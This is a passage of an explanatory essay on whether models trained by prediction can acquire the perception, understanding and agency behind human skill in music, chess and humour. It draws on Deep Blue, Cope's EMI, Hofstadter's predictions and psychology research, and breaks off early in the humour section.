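# Can models trained by prediction acquire the capacities behind human skill in music, games, humour and conversation?

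## What does training by prediction produce, and what is in question?

Many current AI systems are first trained to predict. Engineers collect records of things people have done, such as written text, transcripts of chess games, musical scores and sound recordings, and split each record into a sequence of small items. They then train a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. They adjust the parameters until the network gives high probabilities to the items that come next in the sequences. The result is a prediction-trained model. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Systems built on prediction-trained models now write songs, play chess, tell jokes and hold long conversations.

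People who are good at music, games, humour or conversation seem to rely on more than a feel for what usually comes next. A pianist listens, a chess player understands why a move works, and a comic wants a laugh and tries something else when nobody laughs. Perhaps these capacities are necessary for the skills, or perhaps they are just the way people acquire the skills, one way among others.

### How prediction training works

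In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. The network takes the phrase as input and scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In their toy vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real language models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The same procedure can be applied to chess moves, notes or short slices of sound, because it doesn't depend on what the items stand for.

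Training then looks up which item actually came next and computes a penalty, the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that item. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two, 1/8 costs three, and certainty in the right item costs nothing. If a model gave 1/2 to the next note of a melody and 1/4 to the note after it, the two notes together cost three bits, or 1.5 on average. In the textbook's example the loss is about 1.2 bits if the text goes on with "all" and about 3.6 if it goes on with "that". For a sequence of items $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with $T$ predictions to make, the average is

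$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The backpropagation algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower this average. Gradient descent then makes these small adjustments, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of sequences. At each new position, the model receives the actual item from the training sequence instead of its own guess, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing. The model's outputs during this stage therefore don't affect what it receives next, which becomes important once a predictor has to act.

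A model minimises its loss by matching the frequencies in its data, not by picking the best continuation. Suppose that after a certain phrase the tunes in a collection rise half the time, fall a quarter of the time and repeat a note a quarter of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.5 bits. A model that gives all three equal probability has a loss of 1.58, and one that puts 90 per cent on the rise and 5 per cent on each alternative has a loss of 2.24. Similarly, a model trained on chess transcripts lowers its loss by predicting the moves that people played, including their blunders.

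This number also measures compression. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that when a predictor is paired with a suitable coding scheme, the expected length of the compressed file is the model's loss in bits, so lowering one lowers the other. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that methods built on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary compression program gzip and eight for the raw file. Predictive competence is how well a model's probabilities match what comes next in sequences it has not seen, and it is usually measured by the loss on those sequences. A low loss shows that the model has found regularities in the data, but not which ones or how the network computes with them.

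To generate a melody or a reply, a program picks an item according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Always picking the most probable word gives text that Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often repetitive, while plain random picking chooses odd words too often, because there are many of them and their small probabilities add up. The common compromise is to divide the model's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the textbook's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so a judge who finds a model's jokes stale may be judging the temperature as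 much as anything the model learned.

### What else goes into a deployed system

A base model is a model trained only by prediction. It naturally continues documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a sample from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. The prompt opens a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, a former colleague, for a job he secretly wants himself. The base model continues with David's dilemma and the lukewarm reference he writes. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, because a helpful answer is then the likely continuation.

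After training a model by prediction, developers usually adjust its parameters further in post-training. They use example instructions with good responses, people's choices between pairs of responses, and rewards for success on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a checker can verify the answer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes deployed systems as "almost always" post-trained and compares official base models with the best results from post-trained models that used similar amounts of computation. The base models come close on tests of knowledge but fall well short on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

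Post-training can also make a model worse at particular tasks. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the base model of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 90 per cent on a microeconomics exam, while the version trained on human feedback scored 77 per cent. The two did about equally well across a broad set of tests.

If post-training only brings out abilities that prediction has already produced, a deployed model's skill is still evidence about prediction. Some results suggest that this is the case. Yue and colleagues (2025), whose work Qu (2026) reviews in *Primitives and Paths*, gave base models and their reward-trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The reward-trained models did much better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models often caught up, as we would expect if the training had only made rare successes common. By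 contrast, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two separate operations, withheld the combination of the two, and showed that training on rewards could produce the combination and carry it over to new settings.

Qu argues that the answer depends on what the particular base model can already do. In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some could reliably carry out every step of a task but gained nothing from reward training, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Reward training began to work once they had been given a modest number of worked examples combining the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a limit that is harder to overcome. A model whose prediction training contained only error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct errors, and later training could add the skill only if it ran for about as long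 as the original training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) sensibly concludes that an improvement after post-training doesn't by itself show whether the training made existing behaviour more reliable or made new behaviour possible.

A system's performance can also depend on the tools and procedures around the model. A chess program may combine a network with search, a procedure that plays out possible lines of moves and compares where they lead. A chatbot may run code or look things up, and many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer because their developers trained them to. So when a deployed system of 2026 writes a good song, wins a game or tells a flat joke, prediction alone doesn't explain the result. The clearest evidence of what prediction alone produces comes from base models and from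 small models that researchers train only on game records or music.

The opposite error is to infer a system's limits from its training objective alone, for example by concluding that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues against it by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The analogy seems to rebut the inference, but it gives no positive reason to think that any particular model has rich inner workings of the relevant kind. Whether good enough prediction requires understanding is a separate dispute. Millière and Buckner note that plausible chess moves are not very surprising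 from a model whose training data contain thousands of games.

### Perception, understanding and agency

All three words have loose everyday uses, and a good deal of the disagreement about AI comes from sliding between them.

Perception is picking up the state of something from signals it produces. A violinist hears that the cellist has drifted flat, and a chess player sees from the position of the pieces that a bishop attacks her rook. A comic hears that a laugh was weak, and a friend on the telephone notices the pause before "I'm fine". In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) separates three parts of the idea of sensing: input from the outside world, a rich kind of experience, and a picture-like rather than digital form of representation. The definition here depends on input and what the system recovers from it, and leaves open whether the system has experience. A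 model that takes in recorded sound is at least a candidate for perception in this sense. A model that takes in chess notation is an odder case, because the notation was written by a person who could already see the board, or at least keep track of it.

Understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another, and it has to carry over to new and altered cases. Someone who understands a chess sacrifice can tell that it fails once the defending king has an extra escape square, even if she has never seen that position. A pianist who understands a tune can find new chords when somebody changes its last note. Someone who understands a joke can move it from a bank to a hospital and knows which word has to stay. In conversation, "I have an early start" can turn down a drink or explain a yawn, and a person who understands the exchange can tell which. Millière and Buckner borrow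 from cognitive science the distinction between performance, what a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Altered cases test a model's competence better than familiar ones, since its training data may have contained something very similar to the familiar version. A model may also fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

Agency is choosing actions for their expected effects on a goal, and adjusting them when the actual effects differ. A saxophonist plays more softly to get the drummer to do the same, and stops playing if that doesn't work. A chess player offers a pawn to open a file, and changes her plan if her opponent doesn't take it. A comic cuts a story short when the audience gets restless, and a passer-by giving directions mentions a landmark when the listener looks confused. Philosophers disagree about what a system needs to count as an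 agent. Millière and Buckner summarise Butlin's account, on which an agent is sensitive to the "instrumental value" of its outputs, meaning that it can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think many systems with post-training or added tools arguably qualify. Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, and counts even the pursuit of accurate prediction as a degree of goal-directedness. A base model seems weak by Butlin's standard, because teacher forcing gives it no chance to learn the effects of its outputs.

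### Three ways a skill can depend on a capacity

"You can't make music without hearing" might mean at least three things. It might be a constitutive claim, that hearing is part of the skill. It might be a learning claim, that nobody and nothing could acquire the skill without hearing. Or it might be a human-use claim, that people use their hearing to make music, although music could be made without it. Accompanying a singer at the piano shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false.

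If the constitutive claim is true of accompanying, a pianist who cannot hear the singer has not accompanied her, even if by luck their parts coincide bar after bar. The learning claim could still be false. A pianist deaf from birth might practise with a device that turns voices into vibrations, later gain hearing from an implant, and find that all her practice carries over. On the constitutive claim, she would begin to accompany only once she could hear the singer, but she would already have learned how.

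Suppose instead that accompanists can learn the timing only through years of listening, but that once experienced, they time their playing by watching the singer's breathing and shoulders and no longer use their ears. An experienced accompanist who went deaf would keep the skill. In this case the learning claim is true and the other two are false.

The human-use claim is true alone only if pianists follow singers by ear, but a machine with a sensor on the singer's throat, trained only on recordings from such sensors, follows them just as well. It must be possible to follow a singer without hearing. If hearing were part of the skill, every skilled pianist would still use it, but that would follow from what the skill is rather than being merely a fact about people.

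Chalmers applies several of these distinctions to whether thought requires the senses. He separates having a capacity now from having had it at some time, and claims about humans from claims about all possible thinkers. He considers it very likely that a human born with no working senses, including bodily ones, would never come to think. But he argues that a thinker without senses is possible, because we can conceive of one thinking about arithmetic, for example, and no theory of what thinking essentially is gives a good enough reason to rule it out. He accepts that such a thinker could not fully possess sensory concepts such as "loud", which matters for music. The argument relies heavily on conceivability, and he calls it far from conclusive. Even if it fails, the claim about humans remains distinct from the claim about all possible thinkers.

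De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish contextual, enabling and constitutive roles for live interaction in how people understand one another, and argue that interaction is more than a context. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, criticises that taxonomy and proposes an account based on mechanisms. The labels matter less than the kind of evidence that bears on each claim. Studies of people can show that they use a capacity when exercising a skill, and what human learners need to acquire it. A general claim that learning a skill requires some capacity would be refuted by one system that acquired the skill while demonstrably lacking the capacity throughout. A constitutive claim, that the capacity is part of the skill itself, is harder to refute because its defender can always reply that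 the system's impressive performance was not really the skill, though without a separate argument that reply is only a choice of words.

Which of the three capacities do music, games, humour and conversation each require, and in which of these senses? Can a model learn the skills through prediction without acquiring the capacities, or does enough training by prediction produce the capacities too? What experiment would have different results depending on the answer?

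## Which skills were said to need a mind, and what happened?

Long before anyone trained a neural network to predict text, people claimed that machines could not have, or could not learn, certain skills without particular capacities. Several of these dependence claims were specific enough to test with later machines.

Conversation came first. Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), imagined machines that looked and moved like people and asked how we could tell the difference. A machine might utter words, and might even cry out when touched, but he thought it would never answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, which even the dullest person can do. It might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others. Reason, he argued, is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and no real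 machine could hold enough arrangements for the whole of life. His claim was about the range of things a machine could do, so a machine that beat everyone at one game would not have counted against it.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He wrote that people usually offer no support for such statements, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, inflexible and good for one purpose each. He attributed many of those limits to a lack of storage, and thought that the complaint that machines'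 behaviour has too little variety was really about storage too. This also answers much of Descartes's argument, though Turing doesn't mention him. Turing said nothing further about humour in particular.

Turing also suspected that many of these claims were really demands that the machine be conscious. People who are told how a machine could do something on the list tend to find the method "rather base" and remain unimpressed. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded consciousness openly in 1949, when he refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Even an excellent sonnet could not meet this condition on its own, because the condition concerns what caused the sonnet.

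Turing replied by inventing an oral examination. The examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its comparison, and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Changing a word and asking what goes wrong is a good way to find out whether someone understands a line of verse. It doesn't test Jefferson's condition, though, because someone could accept that the machine understood the sonnet and still deny that it felt anything.

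### Hofstadter's two predictions

In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Davis, quotes the passage. Hofstadter thought that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them could turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

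The other claim was about music. Hofstadter ridiculed the idea of a twenty-dollar desktop box that would turn out the pieces Chopin or Bach might have written had they lived longer. He said that a program able to write such music would have to "wander around the world on its own" and know what it is to be lonely on a cold night (quoted in Johnson, 1997, *Music by the Numbers*, New York Times).

Hofstadter left most of the steps unstated. The chess argument seems to need something like this:

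1. Beating every human player takes the abilities that the best human players use, such as seeing what matters in a position and stepping back from a plan that isn't working.
2. Those abilities are general, so nothing could have them for chess and lack them for everything else.
3. Therefore a program that beats everyone will have general intelligence.

And the musical one:

1. Chopin's music moves us because it expresses feelings that Chopin had.
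2. Only a composer who knows such feelings at first hand can write new music that expresses them.
3. Only something that has lived in the world knows them at first hand.
4. Therefore a program that composes like Chopin will have lived in the world.

Each argument starts with a plausible account of how people do something and rests on the assumption that there is no other way to do it. That assumption is in premise 1 of the first argument and premise 2 of the second.

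### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It won by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead. It used a formula to score the positions at the end of each line, then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. Suppose one move wins a pawn but lets the opponent take a rook, while another neither wins nor loses anything. The program scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so it rejects the move that wins the pawn. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and its engineers had tuned the scoring formula with help from grandmasters.

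Davis wrote his review after an earlier match, which Kasparov won in 1996, but his description of Deep Blue shows how little general intelligence was involved. He points out that the machine could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality". It couldn't answer questions about what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever reach a white one, though a child who has just learned the rules can answer the one about the bishop.

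Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and steering towards that weakness. Davis expected this power of abstraction to matter even if a later program overcame it in chess. He may well be right, but Hofstadter had predicted what a program would need in order to win at chess, and the 1997 result showed that he was wrong about that.

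The result has less bearing on agency, because Deep Blue's engineers had built a narrow sort of agency into it. It chose moves for where they would lead and recalculated after each of Kasparov's replies. Its victory therefore can't show that a machine could play chess at that level without any agency. A network that only predicts moves is a better test, and such networks now play strong chess.

### EMI

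David Cope, a composer at the University of California at Santa Cruz, began writing a composing program in the early 1980s because he was stuck on an opera. As he told Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, he wanted a program that would write in his own style, so that he could object to what it wrote and write what he would have done instead. But he found that he couldn't say what his style was, so he made the program "data-driven", meaning that it analysed a database of existing music and composed from what it found. He called it Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, and later gave it the works of Bach, Chopin and others.

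*Sounds Like Bach*, an essay Hofstadter wrote about 25 years after his book, summarises the method as chopping up and reassembling. EMI searched for structures that recur in a composer's works, cut the works into fragments, and joined fragments from different pieces under two constraints. First, each voice, or melodic line, had to move across a join as voices do in the originals. A line climbing towards a C, for example, might continue in a fragment from another mazurka that starts on that C. Second, each fragment had to occupy a position like the one it came from, so music from the end of a section went near the end of a section. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbours and make sense in the picture.

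Cope wrote EMI's rules for analysing and recombining music himself, so EMI was not trained by prediction. Like today's systems, though, it derived everything it produced from records of human work. It is therefore evidence about whether a composer needs experience of life, but not about what prediction training can teach.

EMI's best-known test took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. According to Johnson, the pianist Winifred Kerner played one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by EMI and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The audience decided that EMI's piece was the real Bach and that Larson's was the computer's. Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

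It was a weak experiment. The audience heard only one piece by each composer, so the result may reflect those three pieces more than their composers. Johnson gives no vote counts, and if the audience had been guessing, EMI's piece would still have had a one in three chance of being voted the Bach. Somebody also had to choose EMI's piece, and there were plenty to choose from (Cope has put 5,000 of its Bach-style chorales on his website). And a human pianist played the music. When Cope released an earlier album on a mechanical piano, the first three reviewers wrote mostly about the performance, which they found stiff.

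Hofstadter's lectures provide somewhat better evidence, since he repeated the exercise many times. He played short two-voice pieces, told listeners that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asked them to vote. Usually about two thirds correctly picked the genuine Bach. If a third of an audience could hear the difference and everyone else guessed, half of the guessers would be right by luck, which would also give two thirds (1/3 + 1/3). So the usual vote is compatible with most people being unable to tell, though it also suggests that some could. Hofstadter adds that those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners.

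At the Eastman School of Music, he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. By his account, nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought EMI's was the Chopin. A student, Kala Pierson, wrote to him that she and most of her friends had made the same mistake, and that the audience gasped when he gave the answer. He used only one pair of pieces and gives no count of how many people were wrong. The experts' mistake is still striking, since anyone who recognised the Chopin would have known the answer.

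### What Hofstadter conceded

In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, Hofstadter describes his first encounter with the program EMI, in 1995, when he found one of its mazurkas in a book by Cope and played it several times at the piano. He says he might not have believed it was a lost work by Chopin, but would easily have believed it was by a graduate student who loved Chopin. He found it new, slightly nostalgic and "not emotionally empty", and asked how emotional music could come from a program that had never heard a note or lived a moment.

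This concession contradicts premise 2 of the musical argument, because it grants that the music was expressive. He could have saved the premise by calling the mazurka empty, but he thought that would be cowardly. In *Sounds Like Bach* he lists three gloomy possibilities: Chopin, music or the human mind may be shallower than he had thought. He says he has reached no clear resolution.

He suggests one way to defend the original prediction. Style has shallow and deep aspects, and a program might capture a composer's trademark gestures but miss the essence. When we hear a few familiar turns of phrase and say that a piece sounds like Chopin, we may be responding only to the gestures. But he then asks whether the shallow and the deep really differ in music, and he leaves the question open. Without an independent way to identify deep style, someone could use the distinction to defend the prediction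 against any result.

He mentioned another explanation to Johnson as his only comfort, which was that EMI "depends on mimicking" earlier composers. Chopin may have needed his feelings to write the mazurkas, but once the mazurkas existed, a program could rearrange them and keep some of their expressiveness without having feelings itself. Premise 2 would then be false of EMI but still true of whoever writes such music first.

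### Forecasts from 2016

By the next set of predictions, in mid-2016, researchers had stopped tying these skills to general intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. On average, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Their median estimates for music and poker were much shorter: 11.4 years for a computer-made song good enough for the US Top 40, 10.8 years for a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, and 3.6 years for playing poker well enough to win the World Series. About 40 people answered each of these three questions, so the decimals mean little.

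The poker forecast was about right. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, although the players' chips were reset before every hand, which is easier to manage than a tournament. It learned by playing against copies of itself and also used search, so its success did not come from predicting human play. The two song forecasts were for about 2027, and AI-generated songs had already reached some music charts by 2025.

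Earlier optimists did much worse. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and one would write music that critics valued. So predictions about machines have not always been too cautious. Turing's warning about generalising from a small sample also applies to anyone who concludes, from machines' success at chess, poker and Bach-style music, that they must master humour next.

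### What the counterexamples refute

Deep Blue refutes the claim that a program needs general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. If we accept Hofstadter's informal tests, EMI refutes the claim that only something that has lived and felt can write a short mazurka that trained musicians take for Chopin's. Both conclusions are only about the programs' output, which covers a narrow range.

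EMI's music was weaker over long passages and in the styles of some composers. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of its Bach sounded like Bach, but that after twenty or thirty seconds it stopped making sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. This doesn't quite fit with his praise for a whole mazurka, though perhaps some pieces were much better than others. Linda Burman-Hall, who played the solo part in EMI's Mozart-style concerto, thought that it did best with restrained and logical composers. It did worse with Bach's son Carl Philipp Emanuel, in whose music she heard him "having second thoughts", wandering off and coming back with remorse. Carrying a thought through a piece and changing one's mind on purpose might require capacities that EMI lacked, or might just have required a better program.

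EMI also did not show that a machine could originate a style. It needed Chopin's mazurkas before it could write a mazurka, and Cope said that its music was beautiful but "maybe not profound". Human composers also learn from their predecessors, so borrowing alone is weak evidence that a system can't originate a style. A fairer test would be whether a system that knew only the music before Chopin could produce something as new as Chopin's music was.

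How a skill is learned is also still an open question, because people with the relevant capacities did much of the work on both machines. EMI could not hear music, so Cope spent years listening to its output and revising the program. When he set it to imitate his own music, he heard the composer György Ligeti in the result and changed his style. Grace and colleagues asked separately about learning the board game Go, which the program AlphaGo had mastered shortly before their survey. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. The median forecast was that it would be 17.6 years before a program could beat the best players with only as much practice as they had.

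## What do these skills draw on in people?

Hofstadter was guessing about how people play chess and compose music, but psychologists have since measured much of this. Some compare strong performers with weak ones. Others study which skills people still have when they have lost a particular ability or never had it.

### What a missing ability can show

Beethoven kept composing after he went deaf. Psychologists call a case like this, in which one ability is missing and another is intact, a dissociation. It shows that a composer does not have to be able to hear in order to compose. It does not show whether a person has to hear in order to learn to compose, because Beethoven heard normally until his late twenties. Most patients with brain damage also acquired their skills before the damage, so their cases are evidence about what people need to use a skill rather than to learn it.

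Some dissociations are misleading. Suppose that after a stroke a woman can explain 90 per cent of stories but only 40 per cent of jokes. She may have lost something that only jokes require, or jokes may simply be harder, so that a general decline affects them first. A second patient with the reverse scores would complete what is called a double dissociation. This would count strongly against the difficulty explanation, because if both tasks drew on one ability, nobody should do worse on the easier one.

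Even this doesn't prove that the brain has a separate system for each task. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, David Plaut (1995) damaged a neural network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place mostly impaired abstract words and damage in another mostly impaired concrete ones, although the network had learned both kinds together. The same caution applies when researchers disable parts of a language model to see which abilities it loses. When two abilities fail together, that is even weaker evidence that they share a system, because a single stroke can damage two neighbouring systems that have little to do with each other.

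### Music

Most theories of musical listening give expectation a central place. In *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956), Leonard Meyer argued that music stirs us by setting up expectations and then delaying or denying them. In *Sweet Anticipation* (2006), David Huron argued that the brain evolved to reward correct predictions because predicting well helps animals survive, and that listeners mistake this reward for a quality of the note they predicted. He thought surprises can also please, because a brief alarm gives way to the slower realisation that the sound is harmless.

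*Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition* (Pearce, 2018) describes IDyOM (short for "information dynamics of music"), a program that puts numbers on these expectations. It counts how often each note has followed each run of earlier notes in a collection of melodies. Longer runs give more specific predictions but occur less often, so the program combines predictions from runs of several lengths. One part learns from a large collection, which stands in for a lifetime of listening. Another starts empty with each new piece and learns the patterns that the piece repeats.

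In Schubert's Octet, for example, one phrase leads towards a high G, but Schubert writes the G an octave lower. After training on 903 folk songs and chorales, IDyOM gives the high G a probability of 0.186 and the low G 0.015. The low G therefore carries about 6 bits of surprise, compared with about 2.4 for the high G. IDyOM is far simpler than a neural network, but its measure of surprise is the same quantity as a prediction-trained model's loss on a single note.

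IDyOM's predictions match listeners' expectations well. In one study, 15 people bet play money on each successive note of a melody, and their winnings measured how expected each note was. Across this and several other designs, IDyOM's estimates of surprise account for up to 83 per cent of the variation in listeners' expectations, though this is the best result, not a typical one. At live performances of solo flute music, listeners also reported more arousal and less pleasant emotion during passages that were unpredictable by IDyOM's measure, and when researchers altered melodies to make them more predictable, listeners rated them as more pleasant. Performers seem to have similar expectations. Twelve professional harpsichordists slowed down as they approached surprising notes in a prelude by Couperin, and the changes in timing predicted how much tension 50 listeners heard.

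A large part of following a melody is prediction, and a program can learn much of it by counting. But IDyOM receives a melody as a list of pitches and times, which a person first has to extract from a sound wave, and it can't represent tone colour or loudness. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* finds that the sound itself contributes to expectation separately from learned patterns. *Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions* finds that listeners' brain responses fit predictions from a short stretch of preceding notes. Such expectations don't explain how anyone shapes a whole movement, and EMI's music tended to lose coherence at that scale.

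Rhythm involves expectation too. People who tap along with a metronome usually tap a few hundredths of a second early, which they couldn't do if they were waiting for each click. *Human newborns form musical predictions based on rhythmic but not melodic structure* reports that newborns already predict rhythm, and experience then shapes this ability. Pearce describes experiments with Balkan rhythms, whose beats are unequal in length. At six months, American babies notice changes equally well in these rhythms and in even ones. At twelve months they do worse on the uneven ones, but two weeks of listening to Balkan music removes the difference, which it doesn't do for American adults.

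The abilities to perceive pitch and to follow a beat can be impaired separately. People with congenital amusia have lifelong trouble recognising tunes and noticing wrong notes, despite normal hearing and intelligence, but many of them can still follow a beat. *Born to dance but beat deaf* (Phillips-Silver et al., 2011) describes a man called Mathieu who couldn't bounce in time to music, though he could follow a metronome and his perception of pitch was normal.

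Musical ability is also separable from language. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin had strokes in the 1950s that left him with severe aphasia, a loss of the ability to speak and to understand speech. *Aphasia in a Composer* (1965), by Luria, Tsvetkova and Futer, reports that he went on composing, and he finished his fifth symphony not long before he died. Isabelle Peretz's patient C.N., who had damage on both sides of the brain, could no longer recognise tunes she had known for years but still recognised their lyrics when someone spoke them. The two cases form an imperfect double dissociation, because one involves composing and the other listening. Maurice Ravel, by contrast, stopped composing when a brain disease impaired his speech and writing. Shebalin's symphony is better evidence because it shows that a man could compose without normal language, whereas Ravel said that he still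 had music in his head, and his disease may have damaged several systems at once.

### Chess

William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Their master placed about 16 pieces correctly and their beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, while the beginner saw single pieces. They tested only three players, but *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* also finds that higher-rated players recall larger groups. The correlation with rating was significant for game positions and not for random ones, though the difference between the two kinds of position was not significant.

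Knowing which pieces tend to stand together is knowledge of regularities in past games, so a model that learned to predict chess transcripts might acquire something like it. Chess players also search. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found little difference between how grandmasters and merely strong players searched, but *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* points out that studies that included weaker players consistently found that better players search more. Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions and measured search depth and breadth that were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. They concluded that experts rely mostly on patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and search when a position requires it.

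Nobody has managed to predict individual chess players' moves well enough to measure how far ahead they think. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They built a program that scores a position by counting features such as unfinished rows, explores the most promising continuations, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They adjusted the program to match each person's moves as closely as possible, then used it to estimate how deeply that person planned and how often their attention lapsed. The program predicted about 41 per cent of moves exactly and, less precisely, how long people took and where they looked.

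Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. They gained 90 points of Elo rating, the scale chess federations use to rank players. A player with a 90-point advantage can expect to win about 63 per cent of the points in a match. van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of the 90 points to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning, and find no improvement in how well people judged positions. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, planning also deepened and lapses became rarer, but judgement improved as well, perhaps because these users began with worse judgement. The estimates depend on the program roughly matching how people think. It estimates that players planned four to six moves ahead, which is more than they reported, and the later moves in such a plan are only loosely worked out. These people had also played only about 100 games, so the result is better evidence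 of how novices improve than of what makes a grandmaster.

Planning involves predicting what would happen if one took a certain action. A chess player might consider what would happen if she gave up her bishop, which may lead to a position no one has ever reached. Predicting consequences often favours the same move as predicting what players usually do, because strong players tend to make moves with good consequences. The two would favour different moves if everyone played a bad one.

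Hofstadter's premise was that winning at chess takes general abilities. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had a correlation of 0.24 with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and almost the same with short-term memory and mental speed. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in skill, and means that the better reasoner of two randomly chosen players would be the better chess player about 58 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.32 in young players and 0.11 in adults. These groups also differed in skill and in how researchers measured it, since nearly all the adults had official ratings and most of the young players did not, so the lower correlation in adults may not mean that experience gradually takes over from general ability.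 Visual and spatial ability, which many people associate with chess, had a correlation of only 0.13 with chess skill.

These figures can't show that chess hardly needs intelligence, though they are sometimes read that way, because a correlation describes differences among the people tested. An ability could be essential to chess and still have zero correlation with skill if everyone who takes up the game has enough of it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests, or roughly 7 IQ points. This suggests some selection, which would lower the correlations among players.

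### Humour

On the usual account of how people understand jokes, which psychologists call incongruity and resolution, the ending clashes with what the listener expects, and the listener then finds a reading on which it fits. In one joke, two fish are in a tank, and one asks the other if he knows how to drive it. The listener has pictured a fish tank, but the question makes sense only if it is a military tank. On this account, understanding a joke requires the listener to predict what comes next and then to reinterpret what came before.

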